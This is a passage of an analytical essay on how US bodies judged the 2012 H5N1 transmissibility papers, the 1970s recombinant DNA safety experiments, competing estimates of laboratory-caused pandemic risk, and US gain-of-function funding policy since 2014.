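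On 29 February Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both studies, announced at a public meeting in Washington that NSABB should reconvene to consider revised manuscripts. He had taken part in the Geneva meeting and said that he and others there had recommended this.

### The vote in March

NSABB met on the NIH campus on 29 and 30 March. The members had two hours to read the revised papers silently in front of about 60 administrators, officials and non-voting members. They heard presentations and a classified security briefing, and reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours. All 18 voting members present recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, with some scientific clarifications.

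NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports unrestricted communication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to pose a "significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, or unless the risks of misuse are so great that "no amount of potential benefits" could justify them. The board applied this test, which makes publication the default and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something. In January the members had described weighing harm against benefit, without a default in favor of publication.

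The wording favours publication in other ways too. A paper that would help a hostile laboratory ten years from now does not pose a near-term risk, however bad the result. The clause about benefits is hard to satisfy if read literally, because under the rule that work should go ahead when p × C < B, some benefit is always large enough to outweigh any finite harm. The board attached no figure to "significant" and did not say how sure a member had to be. The twelve and the six applied the same words to the same manuscript and disagreed as follows.

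| Point in dispute | The majority of 12 | The minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could somebody misuse the paper soon? | Apparently not, as written | Yes, the data were "immediately and directly enabling" |
| How dangerous was the virus? | It did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets | It spread through the air between ferrets and appeared as pathogenic as its parent strain, which is often fatal in people |
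| Would the data help health officials? | They might improve surveillance, risk assessment and vaccine planning | Natural viruses may evolve differently, and looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones |
| How soon would any benefit come? | The revised papers made it clearer that surveillance programmes could apply the findings directly, although the benefits still needed more research to confirm them | Probably not soon, because existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread |
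| What would withholding the data cost? | It could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic | Cooperation was essential, but this did not outweigh the danger |

The experiments involved too few ferrets to settle the disagreement about how dangerous the virus was. Fouchier had said in February that none of the seven ferrets that caught the virus through the air became severely ill. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is consistent with a rate of severe illness as high as about 35 per cent, the value of p for which (1 − p)^7 = 0.05. A flu that infected a billion people and killed 1 per cent of them would kill ten million, and a test on seven ferrets cannot distinguish a virus like that from a harmless one.

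The minority also made a different comparison, between the mutant and the wild virus it came from. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen nothing to convince him that the mutant was any less virulent. The survival of ferrets infected with a mutant virus is evidence that it is milder only if the wild virus would have killed them under the same conditions. The British flu expert John Skehel pointed out that even a virus that was mild in ferrets might not be mild in people.

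Because the evidence was so limited, it mattered a great deal which side had the burden of proof. Those who wanted to withhold the paper had to show that the virus was both lethal and transmissible, and they could not convince the majority. If Fouchier had needed to show that the virus was mild, he might well have lost with the same evidence from seven ferrets.

On 20 April the Secretary of HHS and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a separate argument with the Dutch government about export controls.

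### Why the board changed its advice

In four months, all 18 voters had changed their advice on Kawaoka's paper, and 12 had changed it on Fouchier's. The board said that additional information had altered its assessment of the risks and benefits. Some of that information was clearer data. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said in March that the original manuscript had led members to believe that Fouchier's virus was lethal when it spread through the air, and that Fouchier was now saying something different. Members who had believed this in November had good reason to reconsider.

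But Fauci told Cohen that the revisions were "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about clarifying the old data. After Fouchier publicly presented his clarifications, *Science* contacted seven board members, and all said their views had not changed so far. Casadevall still worried that the virus could mix with others, with unknown results.

Clarification explains even less of the vote on Kawaoka's paper. His virus was a hybrid with a single H5N1 gene. *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reported that he had said publicly in January that it killed no ferrets. A few days later, the board acknowledged in a statement that only one of the viruses had kept its high pathogenicity, but its members still defended redacting both papers. The mildness of Kawaoka's virus therefore can't by itself have changed their minds.

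They also heard new information about the benefits. The majority thought unpublished field data on how H5N1 was evolving reinforced the point that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance. According to Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka thought a better understanding of this point had influenced the board. He had explained that circulating viruses needed very few changes to gain the property he had studied. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, which looked back at the case in 2018, adds that every mutation in Fouchier's virus had already been found in some natural strain, though never all in one strain. If natural strains already had some of the mutations, health officials had more reason to know which ones to look for. This is a plausible reason for the board to change its mind, but outsiders could not see the field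 data it relied on. The security briefing is even harder to assess because it was classified.

The Geneva meeting probably had more effect on whether the board met again than on how its members voted. It left the US government defending a policy that a WHO panel had called unworkable, and it gave Fauci grounds to ask for a second review. NIH then put the meeting's main argument, that redaction was impractical, to the board. Collins told the members that export rules and foreign freedom of information laws made it impossible to set up a system of selective access quickly. Officials also feared for a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples with WHO and receive benefits in return, because countries with outbreaks might see redaction as the United States keeping vital information from them. The members understood that they could now recommend only full publication or none.

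Removing an option can reverse a vote without changing anyone's opinion of the risk. Suppose a board member thinks redaction is best, full publication second best and complete suppression worst. She votes for redaction in November and, when redaction is no longer an option in March, for publication. A colleague who also likes redaction best but would rather suppress the paper than publish it in full votes against publication in March. Keim and several others on the board said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. Ken Berns, another member, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take it on.

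However, redaction was no longer an option for either paper, and only Fouchier's divided the board. The difference must come from the papers themselves, probably from the virulence of the viruses, since the dissenters cited the milder strains in Kawaoka's work. Most likely, losing the option of redaction changed many votes, while remaining doubt about Fouchier's virus kept six members from joining the majority. The size of each effect is unknown because the board never voted on what it would have recommended if redaction had been possible.

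### Osterholm's complaint

On 12 April Osterholm, one of the six, sent a letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and copied it to the other members. It leaked to the press the next day. He wrote that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. He thought officials had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation when they should have been weighing risks and benefits, but he did not allege a "sinister motive". MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* quotes this passage more fully.

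Osterholm's main objection was that the technical experts who spoke did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the outcome would affect their own work. He had wanted the board to hear from experienced flu researchers who did not do that kind of research. Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) reproduces a comment that one such researcher had sent him. This virologist was undecided about the best policy and saw real benefits in the research. But he thought that outspoken colleagues were playing down how much full publication would help other laboratories produce the virus, and he feared a "rush to judgment".

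Osterholm also complained that nobody who worked on controlling H5N1 in animals had been at the meeting to test the claims about surveillance. Officials at the two main international animal health bodies had told him that the data would make little difference without major new resources. He called the security briefing "useless", partly because it left out the danger of irresponsible scientists repeating the work in poor laboratories. He also warned that the board had only postponed the problem, because Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result, not in his manuscript, that Osterholm expected to raise all the same issues.

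Patterson answered point by point on 25 April, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that the agenda was meant only to produce a rigorous discussion, and that she had sent members a draft on 21 March and had found no comments from Osterholm. She said that a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had covered surveillance. She also said that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality, and that many of them had found the security briefing helpful. Osterholm, she added, had himself presented some of the points he said were missing.

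Osterholm and Patterson contradict each other on one matter of fact. He says that he tried to have independent flu researchers invited, and she says that NIH received no such suggestions from him. Her other replies are reasonable but don't fully answer his objection. His silence about a draft agenda doesn't show that the agenda was balanced. He presented the missing evidence himself, but that isn't reassuring either, because it meant that a board member had to give evidence for one side of a dispute he was there to judge.

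Other members shared some of his concerns. Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's full paper, said the letter made "very valid points". Relman thought the process was unbalanced and said he had lacked the time to assess new data that had not yet gone through peer review. Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, said he had followed his conscience, but admitted it had occurred to him that NIH, which funded many of the members' research, might resent a vote against publication. Fauci called the idea of revenge "preposterous".

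The arrangement was a poor one even if nobody acted in bad faith. NIH had funded the experiments, and it also ran the board, chose the speakers and told the members which options were practical. In 2014 Ehrlich proposed replacing NSABB with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. An agency that had funded a piece of research would have only a limited part in discussing it. Such a commission could have invited Osterholm's virologists, but it would still have needed an agency to run a system for sharing the redacted details, and no agency would do that in 2012.

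### What Fouchier said about his virus

Much of the confusion over lethality began with Fouchier. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, collected his public statements in *Science versus Spin* (2012). In September 2011, the newspaper of a conference in Malta quoted Fouchier as saying that his virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus". *New Scientist* reported that it had killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. In November he told *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In January 2012, after visiting his laboratory, ABC News reported that all 40 exposed ferrets had died. Sandman found no sign that Fouchier or his institution had corrected any of these reports.

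On 29 February, with publication in doubt, Fouchier said that the virus did not yet spread like a seasonal or pandemic flu and that it did "not kill ferrets if they're sneezed on". Only very high doses placed directly in the animals' airways had killed them. Sandman infers that Fouchier exaggerated the danger while he wanted attention and played it down once the attention threatened his paper.

Fouchier replied that many of the quotations in the press were wrong. He said he had told the Malta audience that ferrets infected through the air got sick but did not die. He told journalists in London that this fact was also in his original manuscript, "but it was not spelt out". He stood by his remark about dangerous viruses, because a flu of this kind that spreads through the air can cause a pandemic.

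Fouchier's answer is more convincing on lethality than on transmission. The claim that he reported dead ferrets rests on journalists' summaries and on Imperiale's reading of the first manuscript, which the public has never seen. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reports that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, also said the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it from one another, and promised that the revised paper would make this clear. If the first manuscript was unclear, that would explain everything Imperiale remembered. But two publications quoted Fouchier directly as saying in Malta that the virus spread as well as seasonal flu, and in February he said that it did not. When *Science* asked him about the discrepancy, he did not respond.

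Sandman also criticised both camps more broadly. He could predict experts' views on technical questions from whether they wanted the papers published. Those in favour tended to think that ferrets were a poor guide to how the virus would behave in people and that many mild human cases had gone uncounted, while those against tended to disagree on both points. How well ferrets predict the virus's behaviour in people has no bearing on how many mild cases were missed, so the pattern suggests that experts were choosing their facts to fit their conclusions.

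NSABB could have avoided some of this. It relied on Fouchier to describe his own results and gave him 45 minutes on a video link to do so. Keim later said it would probably have been better to interview him in person to clear up any ambiguity about lethality. Asking him in writing how many ferrets caught the virus through the air, and how many of those died, would have worked as well.

### How well the process worked

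The parties complied well, even though nobody could compel them. The journals held two prominent papers for months because of non-binding advice, and the signatories of the pause kept to it for about six times as long as they had promised. Compliance was easier because both measures were temporary. Nobody found out whether *Science* would have complied with a permanent request to redact, since the government never met the journal's condition. Butler and Ledford quote Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who opposed the research, as saying that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably have leaked.

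NSABB also documented its reasons well by the standards of review bodies. It published its test, the vote and the arguments of both sides, so readers can see where the twelve and the six disagreed. But the original manuscripts and the security briefing stayed secret, and much of the field data was secret when the board voted. Ehrlich thought that the secrecy encouraged leaks and false reports, which members could not correct without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

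The process's worst flaw was its timing. The six months between the delivery of the manuscripts and the government's decision were tolerable for an unprecedented case, but anyone who compared Fouchier's proposal with the 2004 list could have raised the issue in 2007, when he started the experiments. A reviewer could then have asked for a safer design, or agreed with him in advance on what he would publish, but by 2011 the choices were much worse. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to check proposals for dual use risk. Epstein concludes that the policy would have caught the H5N1 work.

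The board's first recommendation soon failed because nobody could carry it out. It is much harder to say whether the second was right. Even if nobody has misused either paper in the 14 years since, we could rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an annual chance of misuse above about 19 per cent, by the same calculation as for the ferrets. We would learn almost nothing about the risk that worried the minority, a small chance of an enormous disaster. Making viruses also tends to get cheaper, so the early years may be a poor guide to the later ones.

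A natural H5N1 pandemic would not settle the dispute either, because it would show that the virus could adapt to people, a possibility both sides already took seriously. The majority's claim about benefits is easier to test. It would gain real support if officials found one of the published mutations in a wild virus and, because of the papers, culled a flock or chose a vaccine strain sooner than they otherwise would have. The minority predicted that such cases would be slow to appear, because the countries with the most H5N1 lacked the means to look for the mutations.

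## New evidence as a way to end a dispute

NSABB's vote on Fouchier's paper depended partly on results from seven ferrets, too few to show whether his virus was mild. An obvious way to settle such a dispute is to collect better evidence. Biologists have tried this on a large scale at least twice, with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and with flu from 2014 to 2016. In the 1970s, experiments on mice helped persuade the US government to relax strict rules. In the flu dispute, two estimates of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million, and a large government-funded study could not establish which was closer to the truth.

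### Asilomar and the mouse virus

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. He intended to insert genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus seemed harmless in monkeys, but Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* explains that it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells in test tubes cancerous. Some of Berg's colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might cause a slow-acting cancer in people's guts. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg also had doubts and cancelled the experiment.

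In July 1974 Berg and other biologists publicly asked scientists to defer certain recombinant DNA experiments, although they had no evidence that any of these experiments was dangerous. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organizers expected the first estimates to be partly guesswork and wanted the precautions to change as knowledge improved.

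NIH's first rules, in 1976, banned some experiments and required most work with the DNA of animal viruses to take place in high-containment laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In effect, researchers had to show that their experiments were safe, and they had heard at Asilomar that evidence could lead to looser rules.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, led the best-known attempt to provide that evidence. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents but is not known to harm people. Their team put the virus's complete set of genes into a weakened strain of *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. If bacteria could pass on a tumour virus, the mice would develop antibodies to it. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory in case the fears were justified.

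The bacteria did not infect the mice, although the viral genes still worked and the DNA could cause infection once the researchers had cut it back out of the bacterial DNA. Some of the recombinant DNA also infected mice when the team injected it without living bacteria, though it was far less infectious than the virus itself. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published these results in *Science* in 1979. The results suggested that putting a virus's genes into this kind of bacterium made them less dangerous, probably because the genes could not easily get from the bacterium into an animal's cells.

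The experiment avoided a weakness of clean safety records, which can't rule out a low rate of harm unless they cover many cases. By 1978, scientists had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA in the United States. Even if none had caused any harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm under the 3/n rule would still have been about 1.2 per cent per investigation. But each of Rowe and Martin's mice received far more bacteria than a laboratory worker would be likely to swallow by accident, so a healthy mouse was much stronger evidence of safety than an uneventful year in a laboratory.

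### How much the mice changed the rules

NIH relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, a few months before the polyoma papers appeared, and kept revising them about every three months. Officials had been working on the changes since 1977. By then specialists in gut infections had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, and virologists were arguing that viral genes inside it would be no more dangerous than the virus. The polyoma results can't have started the relaxation, but they probably made it easier to continue. In early 1980 NIH allowed most work with the standard strain at the lowest level of containment.

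Some biologists thought this went too far. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* in 1979 whether the recent experiments had assessed all the risks. Critics objected that one virus in one weakened bacterium could not represent every combination scientists might make. For example, a bacterium that had acquired the gene for a toxin or a hormone could harm its host without any virus escaping. They also saw the infection of mice by injected DNA as a sign that recombinant DNA could carry disease by a new route.

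The first objection is sound. The case for wider relaxation ran roughly as follows:

1. If bacteria carrying foreign genes were dangerous, bacteria carrying a highly infectious tumour virus would be among the most dangerous.
2. Those bacteria did not infect mice.
3. So bacteria carrying other foreign genes are probably safe too.

The experiment supports only the second step. The first step is reasonable for other viruses, since most infect their hosts less easily than polyoma infects mice, but it is much weaker for toxins, which would cause harm in a different way. The objection about the injected DNA is less persuasive, because anyone who wanted to study polyoma was already free to handle the virus itself, which was far more infectious.

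The polyoma experiments were thus much better evidence on Berg's original worry than on the general one. For the general worry, NIH could also draw on the evidence about the bacterium and several years of experience, and it kept stricter rules for some of the cases that worried the critics.

### Two estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic

The flu dispute was about numbers from the start. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and called for a quantitative risk assessment by people with no stake in the result. They made a rough one themselves to show that it could be done.

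They began with reports of infections in US laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated pathogens. From 2004 to 2010 there were four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, during about 2,044 laboratory-years of work. (One laboratory operating for one year is a laboratory-year.) That gives a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Simulations and simple models suggested that an infected worker would start an outbreak that spread widely between 5 and 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives

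0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics had infected between 24 and 38 per cent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of the people it infected. In a population of seven billion, that would mean about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't quite follow from its inputs. They estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

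They presented this as an illustration and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. The best flu laboratories take more precautions than the ones in the data, and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other biosafety levels, so the true rate at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2 per cent.

Ron Fouchier answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, which kept the same basic calculation but adjusted it for his own laboratory. Staff there handle the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, work in pairs with infected animals, and receive a vaccine against H5N1. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond a worker there less than once in 33 billion years, pointed out that the Earth is about 5 billion years old, and called the risk "negligible".

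### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

Fouchier's range per laboratory-year is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's at both ends. His letter gives enough detail to trace the difference step by step.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections counted | 4 | Fewer than 1, because none involved a virus | 4 |
| People exposed | Everyone with access to an average laboratory, about 34 | The 10 with access to his | 3.4 |
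| Extra precautions | No adjustment | Assumed to make infection 10 times less likely | 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | Prevents 65 per cent of infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | Prevent 80 per cent of infections | 5 |
| Virus given off by a vaccinated, treated worker | No adjustment | Assumed to be 100 times less | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Assumed to cut contacts from about 100 to 1 | 100 |
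| Spread in humans | Like a pandemic flu | Assumed to be half as efficient | 2 |

The first five steps make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make an infection about 20,000 times less likely to spread. The larger reduction therefore comes after a worker is infected, although much of the argument was about how often laboratories have accidents.

Putting one side's input into the other's calculation shows the effect. Fouchier's infection rate was one per million laboratory-years. Combining it with the 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread that Lipsitch and Inglesby used gives

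0.000001 × 0.05 = 1 in 20 million, and 0.000001 × 0.6 = 1 in 1.7 million

per laboratory-year. A pandemic is still very unlikely in any one year, but 33 billion years has become less than two million at the upper end of the range. With 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, the expected toll is between about one and 1,000 deaths per laboratory-year. By the rule p × C < B, the laboratory would have to save at least that many lives a year, even if it was as safe as Fouchier said.

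Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, made a similar substitution in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015). He accepted Fouchier's infection rate but assumed a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic after each infection and 140 million deaths per pandemic, which gave 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Because the world faces the risk from all laboratories together, he also calculated the chance of at least one infection across 30 laboratories working for ten years. It was 0.03 per cent even if every laboratory was as careful as Fouchier's.

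### Which inputs deserve belief

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to nearly every row of the table. Fouchier had removed the bacterial infections from the count but kept the bacterial laboratories in the total he divided by. He had also used 1/n instead of 3/n as his upper bound, the same mistake that the RHIC reviewers had made, though correcting it only triples his estimate.

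They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers in the original data had already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so the rate of 0.2 per cent partly reflected those measures. They called his tenfold reduction for extra precautions "arbitrary". Fouchier had admitted that nobody knew how much safer his precautions made the laboratory, but he thought a factor of ten was conservative.

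Their most important criticism concerns quarantine and treatment, because both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed (the figure is invented). Even if quarantine and drugs worked perfectly in the other nine cases, they could make spread at most ten times less likely. Fouchier assumed that quarantine alone would make it 100 times less likely, then multiplied by another 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus. This multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently, and an unnoticed exposure would make several of them fail at once.

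Laboratory workers are sometimes exposed without noticing. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three recent incidents at the CDC in which staff took dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. Fouchier's cabinets and trained staff would not have protected workers in the laboratories that received it. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccines and drugs, if staff got them in time, might cut the amount of virus an infected worker passed on by a factor of five to eight, far less than 100.

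Fouchier had a better case on transmission. A virus adapted to ferrets might well spread poorly among people, and scientists have often weakened viruses for humans by growing them in other animals. But if he is right, his research is also less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which a quarter of the strains that spread among ferrets are dangerous to people and the rest are mild. The risk is then a quarter of what they had estimated, which is still very large by their figures. But health officials who relied on ferret experiments to identify dangerous wild strains would raise a false alarm three times out of four. Fouchier had argued in his original letter that scientists can still learn from ferrets how flu spreads through the air, as long as they check the results before applying them to people. That supports the research as basic science more than as an early warning system.

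Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is not credible, because so much of it comes from factors he assumed and then multiplied together. But Lipsitch and Inglesby made no allowance in their own estimate for precautions that they agreed should be given some weight. The real risk in a laboratory like Fouchier's was therefore probably lower than their range, though nobody had measured by how much.

### What Gryphon Scientific could and could not measure

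Both sides expected an official assessment to do better. Fouchier wrote that it would have the "challenging task" of putting exact numbers on each safety measure, and Lipsitch and Inglesby left the same task to "impartial risk assessors". NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists the parts of the assessment as laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

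Gryphon mostly compared risks. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, presented its results to NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team modelled how accidents happen, how often they infect someone, and how an outbreak then spreads, and compared altered viruses with natural ones at each stage. Work with pandemic flu strains, which is done in stricter laboratories, was about a tenth as likely to infect someone as work with seasonal flu, and work with SARS was 3 per cent as likely.

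The team found that a flu strain that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of the people it infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. For bird flu, making the virus more transmissible was the only change that significantly raised the risk, because natural strains spread too poorly among people to cause a pandemic. This supported Lipsitch and Inglesby's view of which experiments to worry about. But Casagrande said it was impossible to calculate from an increase in spread among caged ferrets how much more a strain would spread in human cities, so he could not say whether the existing ferret strains belonged in this higher-risk category.

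His team also covered theft and deliberate infection, which neither earlier estimate included. If somebody stole a virus or an infected animal and secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents.

Data were missing on how often accidents infect anyone. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the attempt to estimate this in Gryphon's December 2015 draft. Gryphon knew of no laboratory-acquired infections in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal flu, over 20 years. It could not tell whether there had been none or whether nobody had reported them. It calculated that if three had gone unrecorded, all the laboratories together might cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

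Klotz adapted these figures to a bird flu that spreads through the air. Assuming 90 million deaths, he got 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory per year, close to the 14 he had calculated from Fouchier's infection rate. The agreement is mostly luck, because two changes nearly cancelled. His new infection rate was 45 times higher than Fouchier's, and his new chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic was 25 times lower than the 10 per cent he had used before. He thought Gryphon's chance of spread might be 50 times too low, because a single infected researcher could start a pandemic without first causing a separate local outbreak. Correcting for that would raise the estimate to 820 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

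A working group of NSABB (2016) praised the assessment but explained why comparisons were not enough. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk may matter less than a small increase in a large one. The results also depended on which natural strain Gryphon chose for comparison. It compared altered pandemic strains with the 1918 flu, which was already so dangerous that almost no change could make it much worse. The same experiments might have looked more alarming if the baseline had been a milder strain. The working group also complained that the assessment did not express risks and benefits in comparable terms, so nobody could put them into a rule like p × C < B.

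Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, admitted that they had been asked to estimate absolute risk and could not. Human error was the largest source of risk in their model, but they had found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of the other rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of accidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories, and apparently no count of the laboratories themselves. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed a national reporting system like the one for aviation, and about $5 million a year for research and tracking.

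Later counts of accidents have not filled the gap. In a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found published reports from 2000 to 2021 of 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections, eight of whom died, and of 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. These are minimum figures, because laboratories often don't report infections. Nobody can turn them into a rate without also knowing how much work the world's laboratories did in those years.

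### Why the mice were more persuasive

Rowe and Martin also measured only relative risk. They compared bacteria carrying a virus's genes with the virus itself and found the bacteria less dangerous. Scientists already accepted work with the virus, so nobody needed to know exactly how dangerous it was. Gryphon, by contrast, found that making bird flu more transmissible raised the risk above that of the natural virus. NSABB couldn't decide whether the increase was acceptable without knowing the size of the original risk, which Gryphon couldn't provide.

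The polyoma question was also narrow, and researchers could test it safely in mice because polyoma normally infects them. The corresponding test for flu would be to expose people to the new virus, which nobody would allow. Waiting for accidents would also take too long. By the 3/n rule, confirming Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years would take three million laboratory-years without an infection, or 30,000 years for 100 laboratories.

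The parties in the 1970s had also agreed on more in advance. The scientists at Asilomar had accepted that containment should match the estimated risk, so evidence that the risk was lower gave NIH a reason to relax the rules. Critics who had never accepted polyoma as a stand-in for everything else were not part of that agreement, and the experiments did not persuade them. In the flu dispute, both sides looked to an official assessment, but they had not agreed what level of risk would allow the work to go ahead, so they might have kept arguing about whether the risk was small enough even if Gryphon had given a precise number.

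Some of the inputs that Fouchier's critics and supporters disagreed about could be tested safely. Regular blood tests would help show how many laboratory infections go unnoticed, and drills with harmless material could measure how often staff miss a spill or a torn glove. If the two sides agreed beforehand how each result would change the estimate, such studies could greatly narrow the gap, because quarantine alone accounts for a factor of 100. The studies would not show how well a ferret-adapted virus spreads among people, but Fouchier had allowed only a factor of two for that.

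## The tests that US gain-of-function policy has set since 2014

Gryphon could not give the US government a figure for the danger of the disputed flu experiments, so officials wrote funding tests that relied on phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" and "substantial risk". The government has issued five sets of rules since 2014, one of which never took effect. The rules differ in their wording and in who applies the test first. Who applies it first has probably mattered more, because a panel can refuse only the projects it receives.

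### The pause and its exceptions

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that were "reasonably anticipated" to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. Laboratories could still test natural strains unless they had reason to expect the tests to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible in these ways.

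By default, therefore, the government would give no new money until it had written permanent rules, which took three years. An agency head could make an exception for work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", so a researcher could not get one just by showing that the risk was low. Francis Collins, NIH's director when the pause ended, told *The New York Times* that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten, five on flu and five on MERS.

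NIH also decided which of its own projects the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes an ad hoc NIH committee that determined whether risky studies counted as gain-of-function research. In 2016, NIH managers sent the committee some coronavirus experiments proposed under a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance. If the committee decided that an experiment wasn't gain-of-function research, it didn't need an exception to the pause.

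### The 2017 framework

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department, HHS, adopted the P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight") framework. The framework covered any pathogen but set a higher threshold. It applied only if someone anticipated that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen "likely" to be both highly transmissible in people and highly virulent.

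That double requirement resembles the NSABB majority's reasoning about Fouchier's virus in 2012. It is harder to meet than it looks, because if a reviewer thinks each property is 60 per cent likely and the two are independent, the chance that the pathogen has both is only 36 per cent. The reviewer and a colleague could then reasonably disagree about whether the pathogen is "likely" to be dangerous.

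A project that met the test went to a panel at HHS, which judged it against eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer method that would work equally well. At this stage the researcher bore the burden of proof. But before referral, uncertainty favoured the researcher, because a funding agency that was unsure could choose not to refer the project. The agency also made the final funding decision.

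Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, adds to the complaint that the panel saw only a handful of projects. He reports that NIH funded gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the 2014 pause, and that the panel never vetted those experiments after 2017. The projects it approved included new flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. HHS did not announce those approvals, and the public learned of them from a news report in *Science* in February 2019.

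### The policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a combined policy on DURC and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It lowered the severity threshold from highly virulent pathogens to those likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease. It also required the researcher and a local review entity to assess each project first. If they and the funding agency agreed that a project might create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a panel in the agency's department would review it, and the agency would decide.

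This policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", using the "non-trivial likelihood" test that officials reused in 2026.

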